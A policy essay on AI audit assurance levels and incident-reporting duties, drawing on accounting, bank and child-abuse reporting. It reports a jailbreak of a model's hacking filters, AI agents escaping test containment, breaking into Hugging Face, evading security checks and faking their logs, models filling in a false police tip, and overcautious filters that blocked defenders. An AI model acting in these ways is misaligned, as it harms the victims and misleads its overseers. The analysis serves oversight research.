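An auditor with three weeks and a login can rule out less than one with months of access to staff and records. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in these ways. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the audit can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
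| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; use of several versions of one system, plus some internal information | There are no glaring problems in that system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' inner workings, internal records and staff interviews | The company followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
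| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The findings about the whole company are very likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The findings hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

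The levels are expert judgements about what each kind of access should allow. Nobody has yet shown how much more often an AAL-1 audit is wrong than an AAL-2 audit.

A low assurance level casts more doubt on a clean result than on a finding of danger. If an auditor working at AAL-1 repeatedly gets a publicly available model to give expert help with a weapon, a few weeks of outside access are enough to prove a gap in its safeguards. But a model that passes the same audit may still have dangerous abilities that the tests missed. A regulator should therefore take a well-documented failure seriously at any level.

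### What accountants' warnings show

Accountants who audit companies have a much longer record of measurable errors. If they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business, usually for the next year, they add a "going concern" warning to their report on its accounts. Researchers can then check whether the company went bankrupt.

Most companies do not file for bankruptcy within a year of an auditor warning that they may fail. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of these warnings, cites research from the 1990s in which only 10% did. Auditors also miss many failures. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute article, about 40% to 50% of the companies that have filed for bankruptcy since 1988 had no such warning in their last accounts.

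*There's No Place Like Home* calls the other 90% of warnings an error rate. This is the share of warnings that no bankruptcy followed within a year, not the share of healthy companies that receive a warning. Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies go bankrupt in a year, and auditors warned 55 of them. If those 55 make up 10% of all warnings, auditors issued 550 warnings, and 495 went to companies that survived. Those 495 are only 5% of the 9,900 survivors, so the specificity is 95% even though no bankruptcy followed 90% of the warnings.

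Some of those 495 warnings may not have been mistakes. An auditor can doubt a company's future without predicting that it will fail, and the warning may have pushed managers or lenders to rescue the company. Similarly, a report that an AI safeguard is broken can be right even if no catastrophe follows. The developer may have repaired the safeguard because of the report, or nobody may have tried to exploit the flaw. An official judging the report would have to check whether the safeguard was broken and what it protected.

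Accounting researchers can estimate error rates because bankruptcies are public and fairly common. AI regulators cannot wait for enough catastrophes to do the same. They could instead copy the sabotage experiment by giving auditors some sound systems and some with known faults, then recording how many of each they judge correctly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce could make such a trial part of licensing IVOs. The systems would have to resemble those in real audits, and few could have faults, because auditors who expect faults in half the systems may search differently from those who expect them in one in a hundred.

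## What mistaken and excessive reports cost

A report of a danger that isn't there can take a useful product away from millions of people, and too many such reports can bury the ones that matter. The term "false positive" covers at least three different problems:

- a factual error, where the report describes something that did not happen, for example because the tester had accidentally switched off the filter that seemed to fail;
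- an overstated danger, where the facts are right but reveal little risk, for example because the information that got past the filter is in any textbook;
- an excessive response, where the report is sound but the authority does more than the danger requires, for example by stopping a whole model when a repair to one feature would have been enough.

Better testing prevents factual errors. Overstated dangers call for a better way of rating severity, and excessive responses call for giving regulators and police milder powers. The type of error also affects who is at fault, since a reporter can get everything right and still trigger a response that does more harm than good.

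### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models after Amazon reported a weakness in one model's safeguards. This is the closest real case so far to the emergency referral in the FRONTIER Act, because an outside company's finding led to the loss of a widely used model within about a day. However, Amazon was not acting as an auditor, and no law required it to report.

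Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block requests for help with hacking.

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way round those filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

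Other accounts suggest the report was less accidental. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

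On Friday 12 June the government asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

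The order was an export control. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The government eased the controls on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

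### The government's account

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order. Other officials called the order a last resort, and they felt that Amazon's findings gave them "proof", according to a Politico report cited by IAPP. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

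The officials were worried about the model's abilities as well as what Amazon had extracted from it. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, any gap in Fable 5's filters was alarming because of the abilities they restricted, and a developer that played down the gap could not be trusted to close it.

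The government may also have had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described a further suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

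### Anthropic's account and the outside criticism

Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had done what Amazon described but denied that this was dangerous. On 12 June it said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported tests in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

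The company also objected to how the government had acted. It said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, largely agreed. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Getting the results took several manual steps. She thinks it was wrong to call this a bypass, because the model was finding bugs and testing repairs, which defenders need every day. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, which Anthropic had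 given her.

Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the reported results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about this finding.

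Others criticised the government's methods on grounds that did not depend on the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, called for clear rules and consistent standards. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The law firm Mayer Brown explained one reason in an analysis published on Mondaq. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote access to software on a server is not an export, but the order treated it as one.

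| Account | View of the finding | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Administration officials | A real gap in the safeguards of an exceptionally capable model, which the developer refused to close | No false positive |
| Anthropic | The facts were right, but weaker models could do the same | Overstated danger and excessive response |
| Moussouris | The model did ordinary defensive work, and "bypass" was the wrong word | Overstated danger and excessive response |
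| Warner and Bullock | No view needed | A flawed process or legal basis, whatever the danger |

### Which kind of false positive it was

Nobody has shown a factual error in Amazon's report, but there is fairly strong evidence that somebody overstated the danger. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and badly needed the models back, but anyone with the report and access to the weaker models could repeat the comparison. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, but their reported statements do not describe anything the jailbroken Fable 5 did that weaker models could not.

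The government's best argument is that on 12 June officials could not be sure the gap was narrow, because a method that gets past a filter for one kind of request may also work for worse ones. That was a good reason to test the model urgently, and perhaps to ask for a short pause during the tests.

The jailbreak of Fable 5 was a weaker reason for the order officials issued, because the order fitted the problem badly. It also covered Mythos 5, which had few safeguards to get round and was available only to vetted partners, so the jailbreak revealed almost nothing new about that model. The order also restricted users by nationality, although an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, Fable 5 would have stayed online for every US citizen with the jailbreak still working. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions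 Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose.

The danger was therefore most likely overstated, and the response to it excessive. It is less clear who overstated the danger. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers, which is much weaker than a request to shut one of them down. Officials may have thought the finding was more serious than Amazon had claimed.

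The order produced some results the government wanted. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to inform the government of malicious activity. The filter's benefit is small if attackers can get the same help from weaker models. The commitments could be worth more, but the government might have secured them by negotiating, without a shutdown.

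### What the shutdown cost users

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had had it for only three days and could still use the company's older models. They lost the difference in value between Fable 5 and the next best model. Even a small difference adds up across so many people. As a hypothetical example, if it had been worth 10 cents a day to each of 100 million people, the shutdown would have cost them $180 million. The real loss may have been much smaller or larger.

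One customer's losses are on record, but only as claims in a lawsuit. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company's filing, in which it calls the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". A company asking a court to lift an order has an incentive to describe the damage in strong terms. Legion had built its work around a model that was less than a week old when it became unavailable, so the company presumably had a way of working without it.

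The loss was probably more serious for the organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems. Some had it back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its wider group of domestic and foreign partners. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, notes that allied governments were among those relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. Each week without it gave attackers more time to find those vulnerabilities first. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. These accounts include no example of an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access.

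Some costs continued after 1 July. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She also warns that other US developers will adopt oversensitive filters to avoid similar orders. A mistaken report can leave a product permanently worse, because a developer that has lost its product for 18 days will prefer to block too much.

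The shutdown also did political damage abroad, where politicians in France and Britain cited it as proof that their countries depend too heavily on American AI. This damage is hard to put in money, but a quiet report and repair would have avoided it.

### What an AI reporting duty can take from the case

It would be a mistake to discourage reports like Amazon's, because most of the damage came from what happened after the report. The company found a gap in a safeguard, told the developer at once and told the government within days, which is roughly what a good reporting rule would require of an auditor.

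The report reached officials without an agreed way to judge how serious it was. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun to draft one. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily somebody else could find or obtain it.

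If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same. It would score fairly low on the third, because the researchers needed several manual steps. Scoring the second would require further tests. The fourth is less reassuring, because Amazon's team found the method within two days of the launch. Overall, the scores would suggest a quick repair and no suspension.

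An auditor could answer the same questions in a report to the government. The comparison with existing tools is the most useful, and it would often take only days because it involves trying the same task on other models. But developers gain from low scores, so they should not make the final decision about the scale. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could check an auditor's rating before anyone considers an order. According to Anthropic, the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

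Officials should also ask where each warning came from. They may have taken calls from Amazon and at least five other companies as six independent confirmations. Axios does not report what the other companies said, and some could have been repeating Amazon's finding or describing general worries about Mythos. A written report that names the tests and the people who ran them makes double counting easier to spot.

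### How too many reports hide the important ones

Excessive reporting makes every report less informative. This damage builds more slowly than the visible damage a single mistaken report did in June. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) gave the first formal analysis of the problem, using banks' reports of possible money laundering.

A bank watches its customers' transactions and knows more about them than the government does. It reports the suspicious ones, and the government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The bank may be fined if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but if it reports an innocent one, its only cost is preparing the report.

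A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fines can lead to excessive reporting. Suppose a report costs the bank $100, the government later discovers one in ten of the laundering cases the bank did not report, and the fine is $100,000. If a transaction has a probability *p* of being laundering, the expected fine for not reporting it is *p* × 0.1 × $100,000, or *p* × $10,000. The bank saves money by reporting whenever that exceeds $100, so whenever *p* is above 1%.

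Suppose the government raises the fine to $10 million to make banks more careful. The expected fine becomes *p* × $1 million, and the bank reports everything with *p* above 0.01%.

For example, the bank might have 100 highly suspicious transactions, each with a 30% chance of being laundering, and 10,000 slightly odd ones, each with a 0.1% chance. With the lower fine it reports only the first group, and about 30 of its 100 reports are correct. With the higher fine it reports both groups, and about 40 of its 10,100 reports are correct. If the government can investigate only 100 reports and has to pick them at random, it will catch fewer than one launderer on average, compared with about 30 under the lower fine.

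The higher fine brought in ten more true cases and made nearly all of them harder to find. In the later version of his article, Takáts describes this result as more reports providing less information. In the extreme case, a bank that reports every transaction gives the government no more information than a bank that reports none. A fine of zero would be no better, because the bank would have no financial reason to report anything. The best fine is somewhere in between and depends on how many reports the authority can examine.

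The extra reports do damage in this example because the government cannot see how suspicious the bank thought each transaction was. If the bank ranked its reports honestly, officials could start with the most suspicious and the extra reports would do little harm. But a low ranking will look bad for the bank if the customer turns out to be a launderer. A duty to rank reports therefore works only if the authority does not punish reasonable rankings that prove wrong.

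### What happened with bank reports

US banks face the incentives that Takáts describes. Federal law protects them from civil lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file, but they can be fined heavily for failing to file. In 2024 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures that included not reporting suspicious transactions. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from financial businesses of all kinds in fiscal 2023, or more than 12,000 a day.

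Investigators follow up individually on few of the reports that banks file. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). At the median institution, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The banks had an interest in a low figure because they wanted lighter reporting duties.

A follow-up call to the bank is also a poor measure of whether a report was useful. Investigators can search the reports in a database, and a report overlooked at first may help them connect two suspects years later. In a 2020 survey by the Government Accountability Office, more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used reports that banks must file under the same law, including routine reports of large cash transactions. A searchable archive reduces the harm from excessive reporting,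 at least for crimes that investigators reconstruct afterwards.

Evidence from Italy also complicates the model's prediction. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspected banks later filed more reports, especially if the authorities had taken action after the inspection. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, as it would have been if the banks were only protecting themselves. Pressure from the authorities can evidently improve reporting when banks have been doing too little, whereas Takáts's warning is about excessive fines.

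The US authorities have nevertheless concluded that banks were doing some useless work. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published guidance stating that banks need not document every decision not to file a report, and that a transaction close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The agencies left the legal duty unchanged and tried to end the defensive habits that banks had developed in response to it.

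AI auditors would file far fewer reports than banks. If ten developers each had an IVO reporting twice a year, the Under Secretary of Commerce would receive about 20 regular reports annually, few enough for officials to read them all. The dilution would come from minor weaknesses listed within each report. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum severity for listed weaknesses, so an IVO that feared losing its licence over a missed danger could include 50 in each report, leaving officials with 1,000 a year to sort. Requiring the IVO to rank the weaknesses and say which one it would fix first would prevent much of the problem.

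Emergency referrals need more protection from mistaken and excessive use because they are meant to interrupt officials' other work. An archive is of little use for emergencies. If an office received 40 referrals a year and 39 concerned gaps like the one in Fable 5, its staff would probably respond more slowly to the fortieth.

### What child-abuse reporting adds

Every US state requires some people, such as doctors and teachers, to report child abuse if they reasonably suspect it. This low threshold is easy to defend because a child can die if a case is missed, but each extra report can put a family that may have done nothing wrong through an official investigation. A reporting duty for AI auditors involves a similar tradeoff.

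*Child Maltreatment 2023*, the federal government's annual count, estimates that agencies received about 4.4 million referrals that year and judged that roughly half met the criteria for a response. Agencies looked into the circumstances of about 3.1 million children and found about 546,000 to be victims, fewer than one in five. The share would be higher for full investigations alone, because the 3.1 million include children whose families were offered help without any formal finding.

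Some states require every adult to report suspected child abuse. *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared them with states that place the duty only on certain professions. The rates of confirmed physical-abuse reports did not differ, and an individual report was less likely to be confirmed where everyone had the duty. The two groups of states differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the wider duty had no benefit, but it suggests that adding untrained reporters is a poor way to find more real cases.

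For AI, this supports placing the duty to report on people who can judge what they have found. A law that required every user or employee to report any suspected weakness would produce many reports of jailbreaks that are harmless or already known. An engineer with real evidence could still come forward through a voluntary channel.

An unconfirmed report may still be correct. Investigators may believe that a child has been hurt but lack the evidence to confirm it, particularly if the child is too young to describe what happened. Hussey and colleagues (2005), in *Defining maltreatment according to substantiation*, compared the behaviour and development of eight-year-olds from confirmed and unconfirmed cases and found few differences, so many of the unconfirmed reports probably concerned children with real problems.

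A report about an AI system may be correct even if an official can't reproduce the jailbreak it describes. The developer may have already repaired the filter, or the auditor's method may work only on some attempts. A regulator that counted every such report as a false alarm would overestimate the auditors' error rate and might raise the evidence threshold too far. It should record separately whether a finding was confirmed, disproved or impossible to check, and whether a confirmed finding turned out to be dangerous. After a few years, it could use those records to tell whether auditors were getting their facts wrong or overstating the danger.

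## What missed and late reports cost

The clearest AI example of a late warning is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the platform's systems. OpenAI's own staff, rather than outside auditors, saw the first signs, so the case is only indirect evidence about audits. But it shows in unusual detail how knowledge of a danger can stay inside a company until others are harmed.

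### What OpenAI knew, and whom it told

OpenAI trains and tests models in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Models in training reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
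| 5–6 July | Staff find that models have compromised an internal software service, and close the routes they know of | OpenAI's incident responders; the software's developer learns of the flaw |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and models reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public and law enforcement, but not who was responsible |
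| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the intrusion | Everyone |

OpenAI also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies first discussed OpenAI's role on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had already called the FBI, according to sources cited in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

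The May observation did not reach the leaders of the 5 July response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did not know that the models had been exchanging messages, or why that mattered. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys for its live systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

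Nobody independent has checked the account of what OpenAI knew in May. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

### Whether a report in May would have helped

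If a law had required OpenAI to tell the government within 72 hours whenever a model got past its containment controls, a report would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the intrusion.

The duty to report might have had most of its effect inside OpenAI. To file a report, somebody senior would have had to ask the team what it had seen, and the people who handled the alerts in June and July would probably have known about the report. Those alerts might then have led to a second and a third report. An official could easily set aside one report of a model reaching the internet, but three from the same company in six weeks would give the official reason to ask why the company was restarting the tests on 7 July.

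There is a strong case that a report in May would have changed little. OpenAI's staff had better evidence in late June than any official would have had in May, but they let the test continue. When they acted in early July, the models found another way onto the internet within days. A May report would probably have led to a similar repair with a similar result. The government office would also have needed the power to act on the report and people who understood it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reports are of little use inside a state agency with limited authority.

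A duty to report would therefore probably not have prevented the intrusion on its own. It would have had a much better chance of doing so if OpenAI had also had to stop similar tests until it could show that its containment worked. That pause would have delayed OpenAI's research, but unlike the Fable 5 shutdown, it would not have taken a product away from anyone. Authorities can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the danger comes from a model still in testing, because a mistaken intervention does less harm to the public.

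### What Hugging Face could not do

KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. A call from OpenAI on 14 July would have come too late to prevent most of the damage. With a warning on 10 July, when the models found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials before the break-in. But OpenAI did not know what its models were doing that day, so only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, could have produced that warning.

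The delay still made the investigation harder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the staff switched to an open model that they ran themselves. OpenAI had records of what its models had done and could have answered many of their questions.

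Police could also have wasted time looking for a criminal, although the FBI has not said whether it opened an investigation. Once the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, they quickly found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account in both of their investigations.

Other victims had even less chance to protect themselves than Hugging Face, which at least knew that somebody had broken in. The models had also used a customer's account on another online service and taken over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends entirely on the developer to tell it.

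### What other developers could have learned

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to SecurityWeek, and Meta has disclosed a break-in by its own models.

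Anthropic could evidently find these cases quickly once it had a reason to look. Eight weeks passed between OpenAI's first observation in May and its public announcement. An earlier warning could have led Anthropic to start looking in June.

A confidential report to a government office would have been enough for this only if the office had then warned other developers, perhaps without naming OpenAI, that models in testing were reaching the internet. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving governments the power to share such information with companies that may be vulnerable. The annual summaries that California, New York and Illinois plan to publish would be far too slow.

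### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

Only California's reporting duty was in force in July. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The episode caused no injuries or mass damage, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could have applied. Arnold and Llerena think its exclusion for tests arguably did not cover this one, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They are less sure that the models deceived anyone, and least sure that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

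Stronger evidence of deception came later. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published findings that the models had tried to avoid automated security checks, as Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg, and had faked parts of their own activity logs. If California's 15-day reporting period began on 20 July, it ended on 4 August, three weeks before the facts that might have made the intrusion reportable came out. A reporting duty should not depend on conclusions that only a long investigation can establish.

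The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the intrusion as a loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, which was not written by a lawyer, interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. OpenAI could reply that its staff never lost control, but that argument is weak because the staff did not discover the models' activities for over a week.

Even so, the bill might have added little. If the 72 hours had started on 20 July, the report would have been due two days after OpenAI made the incident public. A report in May would have been more useful, but OpenAI's argument about control is strongest for that period, because a team had noticed what the models were doing and nobody outside the company had suffered serious damage. Congress could settle the point by requiring developers to report any unauthorised internet access by a contained model, at least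 for models with advanced hacking skills.

European law has a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, while the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the market, but its smaller part in the intrusion may not have caused harm serious enough to require a report.

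OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, this time on real websites, including federal, state and local government sites. The actions included exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on public data (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact.

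In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing sample tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips, claiming to have seen someone matching "the description in the area". Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

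The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had passed the spam filter, detectives could have followed a false lead in a murder case for more than 11 weeks.

Detection took most of that time. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and took another nine days to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have cut six of those 81 days. To shorten the rest, a law would have to make developers review what their models do on live websites soon after each test.

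The tip would not have been a critical safety incident under any of the state laws. That is reasonable for reports to a state emergency office, but the police department still needed to know. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the White House said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. The duty to tell victims is separate from the duty to tell regulators and can sensibly apply to much smaller harms.

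### A certifier that kept silent

No AI incident has yet shown what can happen when people stay silent about a lethal danger, but a mining disaster in Brazil has. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine owned by the Brazilian company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company that Vale had hired, had declared the dam stable the year before.

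State prosecutors say that TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against the waste suddenly behaving like a liquid. At a factor of 1 the dam is on the point of failing, and experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The engineers discussed among themselves whether they could sign the declaration, then signed it. The mining regulator therefore received an assurance that the dam was safe instead of a warning. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

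Brazil's National Mining Agency reported in November 2019 that Vale had withheld signs of trouble, including a problem with new drains in June 2018. The agency concluded that with accurate information it could have demanded emergency measures that might have prevented the disaster. Its finding concerned only what Vale withheld, but the certifier's calculation would have been an equally good reason to act. The drain problem and the calculation both dated from more than six months before the collapse.

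The authorities could have saved most of the victims by moving people out of the way, even without repairing the dam. Most of the dead were workers, and the mine's canteen and offices stood directly below the dam. Likewise, an official who learns of a dangerous AI model may be able to protect likely targets before anyone knows how to fix the model.

The case also shows the limits of a duty to report. The engineers could already raise the alarm by refusing the declaration, and a rule requiring them to report bad results might have failed for the same reasons.

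### Why missed reports are harder to count

Missed reports are harder to count than mistaken ones because they leave no document, and the people who know about the danger are often the ones who kept quiet. The government's order against Fable 5 shows how much of a record a mistaken report can leave. The order had a date and a recipient, the company affected had every reason to publicise the damage, and one customer sued within 11 days.

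Even after harm occurs, somebody has to trace it to its source. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom. Philadelphia police had the false tip on file as spam for 11 weeks. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and this became public only when Reuters reported it months later. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of the 44 may have been too minor to report, but nobody knows how many other incidents there were.

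A company that opposes a reporting duty can point to lost sales and angry customers, while supporters of the duty have to argue from harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. That argument is even harder to make for rare disasters. Suppose missed reports create a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but after five years there is a 95% chance that no disaster has happened and the recorded loss is zero. Mistaken reports cause smaller losses more often, so a few years of records give a fairly good idea of what they cost.

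After a disaster the bias can reverse. Investigators search for a warning that somebody ignored and usually find one, but they seldom count the similar warnings that proved harmless. The alert of 27 June looks damning now, but to judge the staff who let the test continue, we would need to know how many such alerts they had received that month and how many had been harmless.

Regulators could estimate the number of missed reports by comparing two independent lists of incidents. Suppose developers report 10 incidents to the government in a year, and outside researchers find 20, including five of those 10. The researchers found half of the reported incidents, so if they are equally good at finding unreported ones, they found about half of all incidents. The total would then be about 40, 30 of which nobody reported to the government. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents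 are likely to appear on both lists and less noticeable ones on neither.

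## How sure a reporter should be

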